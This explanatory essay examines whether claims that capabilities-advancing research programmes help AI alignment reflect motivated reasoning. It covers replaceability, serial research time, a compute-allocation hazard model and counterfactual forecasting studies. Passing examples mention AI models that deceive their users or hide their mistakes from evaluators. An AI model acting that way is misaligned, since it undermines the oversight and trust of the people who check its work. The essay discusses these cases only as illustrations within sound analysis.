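# Motivated reasoning in claims that a research programme is good for alignment, and how to tell it from sound counterfactual reasoning

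## What does it mean to say that a research programme is good for alignment?

Alignment research is work meant to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what their designers or users intend, even when the systems are very capable. Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems able to do more, whatever its motive. People who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe tend to see capability gains as a downside, because each gain brings very powerful systems nearer and nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe.

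Many of these people nonetheless work on projects that advance capabilities, and some have founded companies that do so on a large scale. They usually defend the work as good for alignment on balance, or add that others would have done the harmful part anyway. They may well be right, but this defence also suits anyone whose salary or reputation depends on the work, so it raises the suspicion of motivated reasoning. In motivated reasoning, wanting a particular conclusion distorts a person's reasoning, usually without their noticing.

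### One piece of work with two effects

Making a chatbot more truthful is only partly alignment work. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, divide truthfulness into honesty, calibration and accuracy. Honesty roughly means asserting only what the model holds to be true, and calibration is a match between how confident the model sounds and how often it is right. Improving accuracy, however, makes the model more capable. A project could therefore raise a truthfulness score by teaching the chatbot more facts, while leaving it just as prone to mislead. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "capabilities externality" for a gain in general AI capability that arises as a side effect of safety work.

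The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. The method makes models follow their users' wishes more closely, and it also makes them more useful and easier to sell. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that users prefer smarter models, so training on what users prefer can amount to making the model smarter. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, acknowledged a long-running debate over whether RLHF "really" was safety research, and answered that it was, partly because later safety methods built on it. Anthropic files RLHF under "alignment capabilities", a category between ordinary capabilities work and what it calls alignment science, the study of whether systems are aligned.

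Work that improves capabilities can also improve safety. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, makes models more accurate, and Hendrycks and Mazeika cite evidence that it also makes them more robust and easier to monitor. So we can tell little about a project's effects from whether it is called safety work, since two people can agree on everything the project did and still disagree about the label.

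People who ask whether a research programme is good for alignment usually want to know whether it makes differential progress, which means advancing safety relative to capability rather than both together. Few alignment researchers demand that there be no spillover into capabilities. *The case for a negative alignment tax* reports a survey of over one hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, in which about 70% somewhat or strongly disagreed with the statement that alignment research with some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done. (The respondents had a stake in the answer, since such a rule might have stopped some of their own projects.) The current disputes are about particular programmes and about how much spillover is too much.

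### Five arguments and the worlds they assume

"Good for alignment" can carry a weak sense or a strong one. In the weak sense, the programme produced some useful alignment results, and anyone with the training can check this by reading them. In the strong sense, the world is better placed to align powerful AI because the programme went ahead. The strong sense is a claim about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if people carry out a programme and what would have happened without it:

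counterfactual impact = (outcome with the programme) − (outcome without the programme)

If the programme goes ahead, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Anyone defending a programme that also advances capabilities has to show that it is good in the strong sense, because useful results alone do not show that the benefits outweigh the harm. People often make five arguments for this stronger claim.

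**The work helps alignment more than it helps capability.** People who make this claim admit that the work advances capability but think the benefit to alignment outweighs the harm. They are comparing it with a world in which dangerous AI arrives somewhat later and alignment researchers know somewhat less when it does. Critics often appeal to serial time, the calendar time needed for research whose steps must happen in order and can't be sped up by adding people. A programme might produce many alignment results and still do more harm than good if it shortens the time left for such research.

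The claim that someone else would do the work anyway is an argument from replaceability, the degree to which others would have produced the same result at about the same time if this person or group had not. If a team publishes a technique in March that a rival would have published in September, the team's share of the harm is whatever results from having the technique six months earlier. The September date is a guess. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, applies the argument to a whole company. It calls Anthropic's position "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", meaning even in a world without Anthropic, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

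**Alignment needs capable systems to study.** Anthropic argued in 2023 that many of the most serious dangers might only arise in systems near human level, and that some safety methods only work on large models. On this view, a safety group that stays away from the frontier studies the wrong systems. The counterfactual is that the same researchers work on theory or smaller models, or wait. Hendrycks and Mazeika preferred that alternative, arguing that there were already plenty of neglected safety problems to work on, and that safety researchers could let the rest of the field advance capabilities and use the results later.

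One argument for advancing AI now is that it avoids an overhang, which is unused potential, such as idle computing power or untried techniques, that could later allow a sudden jump in capability. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to develop RLHF, wrote that avoiding RLHF "at best introduces an important overhang", because people would underestimate AI for longer, and slower progress now would lead to faster progress later. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, an essay by the London AI safety company Conjecture, quotes him in order to attack this argument. The argument relies on a comparison with an alternative history. *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position*, which defends capabilities research, describes a "counterfactual world" in which the deep learning revolution, the rise of the large neural networks behind current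 AI, came later and ran its course faster. Safety groups such as Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, would then have had less time to do their work.

If AI systems are to take over much of alignment research, it may be worth speeding up the skills they lack for it, such as philosophical reasoning. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes this idea and argues against it. The essayist suspects that the same skills would speed up AI development in general, leaving less time for slower efforts such as campaigning for a pause. A commenter who works on such projects replied that outsiders add little to general skills, because ordinary AI companies already work so hard on them, but can make a difference in philosophy, which gets less attention. Both positions depend on an estimate of what AI companies would achieve without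 outside help.

The essayist also names a crux, a factual question whose answer would change someone's conclusion. The essayist would change their mind if shown examples of somebody successfully improving a narrow skill in a language model by a method with no wider use. Most exchanges on these topics include nothing this specific.

The opponents of a programme rely just as heavily on assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. When Conjecture warns that a slight increase in progress now could bring catastrophe significantly earlier, "earlier" presupposes a date on which the catastrophe would otherwise have come. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published in November 2026 around Anthropic's sale of shares to the public and signed by a broad group of academics, campaigners and technology founders, accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while using "safety branding to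 court investors, employees, and the public". The accusation is close to what critics call safetywashing, which means presenting capability gains as safety progress. Documents can help to establish whether the branding is misleading. The signatories do not address the counterfactual question of whether the race would be slower or safer without Anthropic.

### Rationalisation, lying and honest error

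Nobody can look up the missing half of the comparison, so people fill it in by judgement, which their wishes can bias. Rationalisation is a specific form of motivated reasoning. *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) describes it as a process that starts when a person favours a conclusion because of some factor, such as self-interest, that is poor evidence for it. The person then looks for a justification, and the same factor biases both the search and the assessment of what turns up. Finally, the person sincerely offers a justification that doesn't mention the factor.

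In their example, a woman called Dana buys a newspaper and gets a $20 note in her change instead of a $1 note. She wants to keep it, and within a few steps she has decided that a man who can't count change shouldn't be selling papers, that his papers were wet last week anyway, and that everyone keeps the money in such cases. If she had watched a stranger pocket the $20, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

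Schwitzgebel and Ellis offer two tests, both of them counterfactual:

- *Test A.* If these justifications had not been available, the person would have stayed about as confident, either finding others or giving up on justifying the belief.
- *Test B.* If the person had not had the preference, the same justifications would not have seemed good enough.

An invented case shows how the tests apply to AI research. An engineer receives an offer from a leading AI company and badly wants to accept. She has never considered whether such jobs do harm, but that evening she becomes convinced that they do not, because she guesses that rival companies are only six months behind and would soon do the same work. If she learned that the rivals were three years behind, she would switch to arguing that alignment research needs capable systems to study (Test A). If a friend had used the six-month figure to defend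 a job at a company the engineer disliked, she would have asked where the figure came from (Test B).

Her claim could instead be a lie or an honest mistake. If she privately believes that the rivals are three years behind and tells her friends they are six months behind, she is lying. Schwitzgebel and Ellis don't count deliberate lies as rationalisation, which requires that the person accept the justification at least weakly and for a time. If she has no particular wish for the job and took the six-month figure from a news report that proved wrong, she has made an honest mistake. Her friends hear the same sentence in each case. Safetywashing doesn't belong to any one of these categories, since a company can present capability gains as safety progress either cynically or sincerely.

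It is sometimes reasonable to start from a conclusion and then look for reasons. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine an ice cream makers' lobby that publishes a study showing that eating large amounts of ice cream lengthens life. A reader who expects flaws in the study and looks for them is reasoning backwards from a conclusion, but has good grounds for doing so. A reader may treat an AI company's study of its own safety benefits the same way.

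The two tests are only diagnostic aids. Schwitzgebel and Ellis say that passing them is neither necessary nor sufficient for rationalisation, and that rationalisation comes in degrees. A preference may make someone moderately confident when their evidence supports only a slight leaning. This mild form probably matters a good deal for research programmes, where someone can be right that the work helps and still overestimate how much. The tests also share a difficulty with the claims they would be used on, because both depend on counterfactuals that nobody can observe. To apply Test B to the engineer, an observer has to know how she would have reasoned if she hadn't wanted the job.

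### A biased arguer and a false claim

Whether an arguer is biased and whether the claim is true are different questions. Schwitzgebel and Ellis allow that even a habitual rationaliser will sometimes find strong reasons that a careful, disinterested thinker would also have accepted. They describe people who start with a prejudice, investigate, and find fully satisfactory grounds for what they already believed, which then become the real basis of the belief. They also mention the old story that the structure of benzene came to its discoverer in a dream. The structure was right even though the dream was no evidence for it. An arguer with nothing to gain can also be wrong, for example by misjudging how fast a rival would have moved.

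Joe Carlsmith, who co-led the writing of Claude's constitution, explained the move to Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). Carlsmith planned to remain financially comfortable even if the company's shares lost value, but still acknowledged "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A reader objected that declining the shares would have been a basic precaution for someone whose job might involve judging whether further training was safe. Even if the reader is right and the shares do sway Carlsmith's judgement, the bet in the constitution is no less sound, because owning shares doesn't change whether powerful AI is coming regardless or whether a safety-focused company at the frontier improves matters.

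The shares do affect how far anyone should rely on Carlsmith's word. If an argument rests on evidence that others can inspect, they can judge it without considering who made it. But a counterfactual argument often rests partly on the arguer's own estimate, such as that rivals are six months behind or that a technique was about to be discovered anyway. The arguer's interests affect how far others should trust such an estimate. They are a reason to look for other evidence about the rivals, but they do not show that the rivals were slow.

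Money is the usual reason for suspicion. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether it makes a moral difference if people "get paid billions of dollars along the way" while building a dangerous technology more safely than their competitors would. Soares admits to having no confident answer about what is right in such circumstances. Critics have interests too. Soares's institute, a non-profit, has long warned of catastrophe from AI and has that public position to defend, and the signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* include founders of other AI companies. Schwitzgebel and Ellis warn that assuming too quickly that other people are rationalising can itself be a rationalisation, an excuse for dismissing what they say.

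## What would a sound counterfactual argument contain?

To tell whether bias has spoiled an argument, it helps to know what a good version of the argument would look like. Suppose a laboratory defends a project by saying that it helps alignment more than it helps capability, and that rivals would have made the capability gain anyway. Before anyone could check this, the laboratory would have to supply:

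- a named alternative world. If the laboratory dropped the project, its staff might do other alignment work, join a rival or leave the field, and the project looks better against some of these than others.
- a mechanism, meaning the steps that lead from the project to a better chance of aligning powerful AI. "Evaluators will use our tool to catch models that deceive their users" describes one. "We care about safety" doesn't.
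- sizes for the benefit and the cost, in units that allow a comparison.
- an estimate of replaceability for the benefit as well as the cost.
- a deadline, because alignment work helps only if people finish it before the systems that need it arrive.

The laboratory can only estimate most of these, but even a rough figure gives other people something to dispute.

### Choosing the alternative world

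Scholars of history and world politics have long had to judge counterfactual claims, and Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin (1996, reissued 2020) proposed six criteria for telling plausible ones from implausible ones. The criteria apply to claims of the form "if X had been different, Y would have been different", where some general beliefs about how the world works, called "connecting principles", lead from X to Y. The AI examples in this list are invented.

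1. *Clarity.* The arguer says exactly what X and Y are. "Without us, AI would be less safe" is too vague. "If we had kept this method secret, fewer companies would now test their models for deception" is clear enough to argue about.
2. *Logical consistency*, also called cotenability. The connecting principles have to be compatible with one another and with X.
3. *Historical consistency.* X should change as few well-established facts as possible. A world in which one laboratory delays one paper is easier to reason about than a world without neural networks.
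4. *Theoretical consistency.* The connecting principles should agree with well-established theory.
5. *Statistical consistency.* They should also agree with well-established statistical patterns, such as how often two laboratories reach the same result within a year, if anyone has counted.
6. *Projectability.* The principles should have implications that people can test elsewhere. If "rivals copy everything within six months" excuses one release, it should hold for other releases too.

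Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, uses a breakfast of oatmeal to test the demand for clarity. Would Virmajoki have eaten bread if there had been no oatmeal in the kitchen? If nobody had gone shopping, there would probably have been no bread either. If the children had finished the oatmeal, the bread would still have been there. Virmajoki doesn't find this ambiguity very worrying, because we can imagine the oatmeal gone and the rest of the kitchen unchanged.

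That solution works less well for a laboratory deciding whether to start a project. Dropping the project would free researchers and computers for other work, and the comparison would have to include that work.

The arguer also needs to state whether rivals' responses are held fixed or allowed to vary. Virmajoki uses the example of the western front in the First World War, where each side countered the other's offensives and the lines hardly moved. We can ask what an offensive would have achieved with the enemy's response held fixed, or with the enemy free to respond. Both questions are legitimate, but it is easy to slide between them in arguments about AI. A defender might let rivals respond freely when discussing the harm, since they would have done the work anyway, and then hold their response fixed when discussing the benefit.

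The standard example of a cotenability problem concerns railroads. The economic historian Robert Fogel claimed that without them the American economy of the 19th century would have grown only slightly more slowly, partly because Americans would have invented the internal combustion engine earlier. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a theory of invention that predicts cars fifty years early should also predict railroads. Virmajoki agrees that the principles must be consistent with one another, but thinks the criterion is too strict when it also requires X to be consistent with them. For example, we can sensibly ask what would follow if a bacterial culture held 8,000 cells at a moment when its growth rate allows only 4,000.

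Someone defending an AI project can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose a laboratory says that rivals would have made its discovery within months, but then takes sole credit for the discovery's alignment benefits. Those rivals might well have found the benefits too. The laboratory may have a good reason to think they wouldn't have, but it needs to give that reason.

Tetlock and Belkin found it disturbing that each school of thought could produce its own favourite counterfactuals. Virmajoki is less troubled and recommends mapping the range of histories that different theories allow. Virmajoki also doubts that testing will settle much, because a failed prediction may be due to some side assumption, and people who have to decide now can't wait for the results. For an AI project, mapping the range means working out the project's effect in several alternative worlds. A defence of the project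 that succeeds in only one of them is weak, particularly if the defender picked that one.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

The claim that others would have done the harm anyway is much older than the worry about AI. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Glover, 2003, in Polish translation). Glover imagines a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job. Glover thinks this argument is very hard to rebut for anyone who judges actions by their consequences. The argument also excuses far too much, since someone is always willing to be a hired killer or a police torturer.

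Glover doesn't think it helps to give the common reply of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. The philosopher David Lyons had argued that this question has to include everything relevant about the act, including the fact that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job. With that included, the question tends to have the same answer as asking what happens if this one scientist takes the job.

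Glover thinks side effects are a more promising reason to refuse. A scientist who refuses can look for useful research, while the other applicants may not care whether their work is useful. Accepting lends the field some prestige among colleagues, and refusing on principle may slightly improve the moral climate of science. A scientist who accepts and plans to work as slowly as possible will have to pretend for years, and the dishonesty may spread to the rest of their life. Glover concedes that these effects might not be enough to justify refusing for an obscure scientist with a large family to feed and little chance of another job.

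Glover pays special attention to spirals, in which the number of people doing something affects how many others do it. People sell a currency because others are selling it, and when a party loses votes, voting for it starts to seem like a waste. AI companies may race partly because they see others racing. If so, a company that joins the race affects how hard the others race, and "they would have raced anyway" is only partly true.

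A related excuse is that one contribution is too small to matter. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village, each taking one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. A week later, troubled by conscience, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred plates. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes, using what he calls the principle of divisibility, that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the noticeable harm. If a thousand papers each bring dangerous AI forward by less than a day, the researchers who wrote them are in much the same position as the bandits.

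Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, describes a worry that Glover raises. If people generally believed that a seemingly wrong act was acceptable whenever it made no difference, they would rationalise terrible behaviour by arguing badly that it made no difference. A consequentialist might then want to keep the principle secret, even while believing it.

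Good results can be replaceable too. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines a graduate called Sophie who could work as a doctor for a charity and save ten lives a week. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she declined, someone nearly as good would take the post and save perhaps nine. By taking it, Sophie saves about one extra life a week. If she instead took a high-paying job and donated most of her pay, hardly any of the benefit would happen without her, because the person who would otherwise hold that job would probably donate very little.

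MacAskill reasons about harm in the same way. If Sophie turns down an engineering job at a petrochemical company, another engineer will take it, so taking the job probably adds little to carbon emissions. He doesn't extend this conclusion to hit men or camp guards, partly because such a career would discredit the idea of earning money to give away.

### One project in numbers

An invented example shows how far replaceability can support the case for an AI project. A programme produces 600 researcher-months of useful alignment work (A), but it also advances capabilities and brings dangerous AI forward by 2 months. The alignment field does 500 researcher-months of work each month, so it loses 2 × 500 = 1,000 researcher-months (C) that it would otherwise have had before dangerous AI arrived.

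Let qA be the chance that nobody else would have produced the benefit, and qC the chance that nobody else would have produced the cost. Then:

net effect = qA·A − qC·C

If both chances are 1, so that nobody would have replaced anything, the programme does harm, because 600 − 1,000 = −400. Other values give other answers:

| qA | qC | Net effect, in researcher-months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | +100 |
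| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −200 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −40 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | −380 |

When the two chances are equal, the net effect is q × (600 − 1,000), or −400q. Making q smaller shrinks the harm but never turns it into a benefit. So a defender who says "it would all have happened anyway" has shown only that the programme matters less than people think. Likewise, if a programme does more good than harm, critics can't show that it is harmful by saying that everything it did was replaceable.

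To break even, this programme needs qA to be about 1.67 times qC, because C is 1.67 times A. Suppose a defender persuades everyone that rivals were very likely to make the capability gain, so that qC is only 0.2. The defender must still show that qA is at least 0.33, meaning there was at least a one-in-three chance that nobody else would have produced the alignment work.

Replacement is usually partial. If a rival would have published the same technique later, dangerous AI might still have arrived 1.5 months sooner rather than 2. The programme is responsible for the remaining half a month, a quarter of the speed-up, so we can set qC to 0.25. Each q is then the share of the effect that depends on the programme, averaged over what others might have done.

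C, the research time lost, also depends on how fast the field grows. An earlier arrival removes the last two months before dangerous AI, and the field may be larger by then. If it is then doing 1,000 researcher-months of work a month, C doubles to 2,000 and the programme needs qA to be 3.33 times qC. A defender could answer that early work is worth more because later work builds on it. That may be right, but the defender would have to state how much to raise A.

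### When the harm is easier to replace than the benefit

The defence in this example depends on qA being well above qC, which could easily be true. If five companies are trying to make models write better code and one small group is studying whether those models hide their mistakes, someone else would probably produce the coding gain anyway, but perhaps nobody else would do the study. MacAskill's argument about Sophie has this structure, and it is persuasive because he looks at who would take each job and what that person would do.

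The asymmetry is much harder to defend when one result produces both effects. Suppose a single training method makes models more obedient and more useful. Any rival who found the method would get both benefits, so qA and qC should be nearly equal. A defender could still argue for a higher qA by pointing to something extra, such as safety tests that the team ran and a rival would have skipped. But the higher qA would apply only to the benefit from those tests, so A would have to be reduced to that benefit alone.

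Competition for alignment jobs and money also lowers qA. If a laboratory turned away fifty good applicants for an alignment post, the person it hired is in the same position as Sophie at the charity. If a funder would otherwise have given the grant to another alignment group, that group would have done part of the 600 researcher-months of work.

Critics need evidence about rivals to support their asymmetries, just as defenders do. Someone who says that any competent group could have done a company's safety research, but that only this company could have set off the race, is assuming a low qA and a high qC. In the invented programme, values of 0.2 and 0.5 give −380, almost as bad as if nothing were replaceable. The critic may be right, since an unusual idea is less likely than a mainstream one to turn up elsewhere within months, but that has to be shown for the case at hand.

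### Work that cannot be hurried

Adding up researcher-months makes sense only if they are interchangeable. Soares (2022), in *A note about differential technological development*, argues that they often aren't. He offers a toy model in which aligning a very powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be done in parallel, in pieces that take five years each, so adding people would get them done sooner. The other 100 are four serial strands that each take at least 25 years.

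If powerful AI is 26 years away, the four strands finish with a year to spare. Research that brings AI forward by 2 years leaves 24, and none of the strands is complete in time. This is true even if the same research delivered all 900 years of the parallel work, so no value of A in the formula makes up for the loss. Soares thinks people who claim to make more alignment progress than capability progress are mostly doing parallel work while reducing the time left for serial work. He counts observing how current systems behave as fairly parallel, and finding the right concepts for thinking about minds as serial.

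The result in this example depends heavily on when AI arrives. If AI is 40 years away, losing 2 years does no harm in the model, because 38 years is plenty. If AI is 20 years away, the strands would have failed anyway. The loss is decisive only if AI is between 25 and 27 years away. Nobody knows the date, so it is better to treat the loss as a lower chance of having enough time. Someone who thinks AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 40 years from now would put the chance of getting the full 25 years at 50%. Losing 2 years lowers that to about 43%, which is a serious reduction, but a large enough benefit might outweigh it.

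Soares says his real view is more complicated than the toy model, though he expects serial time to be a key resource. The model assumes that alignment is all or nothing, that the serial part has a fixed length, and that capability work brings the date closer. Readers of the note questioned each assumption. One pointed out that there was no matching model for building AI. If that also has a serial part, then speeding up only the parallel part of capabilities research might hardly change the date, though the same reader guessed Soares would say that little serial work remained in capabilities research. Another thought a rough "craft" of alignment might be good enough for AI at about human level, which could then help with whatever came next.

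A third reader pointed out that the examples came from mathematics and theory, and that engineering speeds up a great deal when more people join, as it does in wartime. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, and that a large number of engineers can help only after someone works out what a solution would involve. I can't tell from the exchange which view is right, because they disagree about what kind of problem alignment is.

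One researcher in the discussion asked for numbers, arguing that almost everything people do affects the date of powerful AI a little, and that other effects, such as its developers' attitudes, often matter more. The researcher cared most about the time between understanding roughly how to build such an AI and having one far beyond human ability, and guessed that each doubling of that time might be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future. Keeping real systems close to the best that is technically possible might lengthen this period. Another participant asked why capabilities research would lengthen it, when the research could just as well make both its start and its end come sooner.

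*Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*, a short forum exchange, traces the serial-work claim back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, and links to an interview in which Paul Christiano appears to reject it. If AI systems did the serial steps many times faster than people, 25 years of human thought might fit into far fewer calendar years. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith considers automating this work especially important and examines how difficulty in evaluating the results might prevent it. A defender who relies on automation therefore has to explain how anyone would know that the fast work was good.

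### When slower progress adds risk

In Soares's model, extra time is valuable whenever serial work remains unfinished. Extra time can also be dangerous if powerful systems are already running and could do damage on any given day. Gan (2026) combines both effects in one model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

A single laboratory divides a growing stock of computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%, and the laboratory takes 18 months to get from an automated coder to a system that outperforms top experts. A regulator wants to minimise the chance that people permanently lose control of AI, but it must not take too much service away from customers or delay any capability milestone by more than 12 months.

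The danger at any moment, which Gan calls the hazard, is:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

F is the level of capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The term h(F) is state risk, which builds up while a system of that level is in use. The term with k(F) is step risk, which comes from each gain in capability, however slowly the laboratory makes it. Slower progress therefore adds state risk but does not change step risk. Safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion.

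Gan starts from an allocation in which customers have already given up enough computing power to raise the safety share to 14.77%, and asks where the next unit for safety should come from. Taking it from capability research reduces hazard by 25% more than taking it from customers. Both options add the same amount of safety research, so the difference comes from slowing capability. On Gan's scale, this slowing adds 1.002 by giving safety knowledge more time to build up and subtracts 0.183 by lengthening exposure. The net gain of 0.819 is about a quarter of the 3.285 that the safety research itself provides.

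The advantage depends on safety research being productive. Gan sets its productivity to match a judgement that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Both percentages come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says they are not estimates. If safety research is less than 16.3% as productive as this, slowing capability research adds risk on balance. At a tenth of the baseline, the benefit of the extra time is 0.555 and the harm from the exposure is 0.900. Even then, moving computing power from capability to safety lowers the hazard, because the safety research does some good, but taking it from customers lowers the hazard more. If nobody learns anything about safety, slower progress only adds exposure. If all the danger is step risk, exposure does no harm, and extra time helps as long as people are learning.

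The 25% figure also leaves out what customers lose. Slowing capability research delays better models and the day when the laboratory can hand its research computers over to customers. If customers could use all of that computing power, taking the next unit from them would reduce the hazard by 0.084 per unit of lost service, compared with 0.062 for taking it from research. If they could use none of it, the figure for research would be 0.111, and it would be better to take the unit from research.

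Gan and Soares differ on whether more effort can make up for lost time. In Gan's baseline, half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and the other half has diminishing returns, so doubling safety's share of computing power from 5% to 10% raises learning by about a fifth. At that rate, a laboratory that finished in 16 months instead of 18 but doubled its safety share would still learn slightly more about safety. In Soares's model, if a strand of research is left unfinished, no amount of extra effort makes up for the lost time.

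Gan's model is a good example of an explicit counterfactual argument. It specifies the alternative, a mechanism, effect sizes and a deadline, so a reader who dislikes the result can change an input. It leaves out replaceability, using a 12-month limit on delay instead of modelling how rivals would respond. It also requires every policy to reach the final level of capability, so it can't be used to assess a proposal to stop permanently. But on Gan's assumptions about state risk, slowing down increases the danger if safety research achieves almost nothing. A critic who believes that current safety research is this ineffective, and that AI companies should slow down rather than stop, therefore needs to say which assumption is wrong.

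## Why are these claims so hard to check?

Readers of Gan's model can change any input and see what follows, but the model doesn't show which inputs are true. Any well-built argument about a research programme has this problem. A laboratory might specify a counterfactual, describe the mechanism and estimate each effect, and outsiders could still be unable to check the estimates. The reasons for this cause as much trouble for a programme's critics as for its defenders.

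### Only one history happens

Because we see only one history, people on opposite sides of a debate can both feel vindicated by it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock recalls seeing this happen with the Soviet Union in EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*. In the mid-1980s, American liberals mostly feared that President Reagan's hard line would push Soviet leaders into harsher repression, while conservatives thought the Soviet system would never change. Mikhail Gorbachev then introduced reforms more radical than anyone had expected, and the Soviet Union fell apart. Conservatives concluded that Reagan had won the Cold War, while liberals concluded that the Soviet economy was crumbling and the changes would have happened anyway.

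Tetlock points out that both statements sound like plain facts but depend on an imagined history in which Reagan lost the 1980 election. The claim that rival companies would have built a certain AI system anyway has the same form. We can look up what the rivals did after the system came out, when they could copy it, but that doesn't settle what they would have done without it.

Forecasts are easier to score, so Tetlock began collecting them. By 2005 he had about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, on questions such as whether multi-ethnic states would hold together or countries would go to war. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), the experts were overconfident, struggled to beat even simple statistical models, and showed self-serving biases when reasoning about counterfactuals. Tetlock says that when they were 85% confident, they were right roughly 65% or 70% of the time.

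One self-serving argument is the close-call counterfactual, a claim that events nearly turned out differently. Someone who had forecast that the Soviet Communist Party would keep power could argue that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 almost succeeded, so the forecast was almost right. History does contain close calls, so the argument may be correct. It becomes suspicious if the same person never says that a successful forecast was almost wrong.

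Both sides of the AI debate can use this defence. A researcher whose safety method failed can say that it would have worked if the company had not rushed the release. A critic who predicted a disaster that didn't come can say that it almost happened.

### Testing "what if" in simulated worlds

In a simulation, researchers can go back, change one thing and see what happens. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, used this idea in its FOCUS programme. In the programme outline, *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, IARPA wrote that hardly anyone had measured how accurate counterfactual forecasts are. It also saw little evidence that the lessons organisations draw from past failures are usually right.

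IARPA's FOCUS programme asked analysts how history would have differed if somebody had acted differently on a given date. Nobody can re-run real history, so hundreds of people made such predictions about complex simulations, according to IARPA's later summary, *Intelligence Value*. Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* reports that these included a pandemic simulator and the computer game Civilization V. IARPA credits the programme with making analysts better at learning from the past, but its summary gives no accuracy figures.

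*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) describes one IARPA-funded competition of this kind. Teams of three spent 12 hours over six days analysing simulated games and answering 18 "what if" questions. Team members listed at least five causes of the outcome, made forecasts, discussed their disagreements and revised their forecasts. The researchers then tried different ways of combining the forecasts. Using several forecasts from each person, including the early ones, lowered the error score by 0.0066 compared with a simple average. Giving more weight to people who had been more accurate about the factual outcome raised it by 0.0019, and weighting by teammates' confidence ratings raised it by 0.0034. These differences are tiny, but they don't support relying on the judgement of the person whom colleagues trust most.

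*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) ran a similar test on AI models, using Freeciv, an open-source relative of Civilization. The researchers gave each model a report on a game at turn 60. They then copied the saved game, made one change, such as turning a civilisation into a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury, and played the copy forward to find the right answers. Telling nine models about the change moved their forecasts closer to the truth by an average of 0.013 to 0.062, depending on the model and the change. On the error scale used for yes-or-no questions, 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 did much worse when the question mentioned the switch to a republic, and its error score rose from 0.169 to 0.360. An irrelevant "if" clause made almost no difference, so the model seems to have reacted to the change itself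 and misjudged its effects. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Ten people also tried the game on ordinary forecasting questions with no "what if". Their combined forecasts had an error of 0.154, slightly worse than the 0.152 from spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. The pilot was too small to show much about human ability.

These experiments show that a "what if" question can have a right answer that forecasters fail to find. But they are a poor guide to how well anyone judges AI companies, because the computer opponents in Freeciv follow fixed rules, while AI companies watch one another and change their plans.

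### A choice of imaginary worlds

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a given project, so people can assume whichever alternative suits them. In *What just happened?* (August 2026), Richard Ngo, who worked at the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI, says he thinks the alignment community's plan of "differentially advancing alignment over capabilities" made people less rational. He argues that the future could go in many ways, and so could the past if the project had never happened, so a clever person can nearly always find a scenario in which the project helps. Money, prestige or a strong wish to make a difference then leads people to concentrate on those scenarios. Ngo says the result inside AI companies was "extremely motivated reasoning about counterfactuals in which alignment-branded interventions didn't happen".

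Ngo also argues that advancing alignment is hard to distinguish from other goals, such as preventing overhangs or buying time for later alignment work. A team that wants to build a better chatbot can therefore switch to a new justification whenever someone refutes the last one. Each justification needs different evidence, but all of them count as helping alignment, so the project can continue unchanged.

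Overhang arguments are especially hard to refute. Ngo says people would pick whichever input to AI progress they wanted to speed up and assume that something else would hold progress back later. If events then go badly, a defender can still say they would have gone worse otherwise, since, as Ngo puts it, "we can always construct counterfactuals which are worse than our current situation".

One of Ngo's examples is WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI project that let a language model browse the internet. Ngo, who joined OpenAI that year, remembers John Schulman, a senior researcher there, presenting it as alignment work, roughly because models that can look things up will be more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch drew many billions of dollars into AI. Browsing may well have made the model's answers more truthful, but that alone doesn't show that the benefit outweighed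 the effect of that investment.

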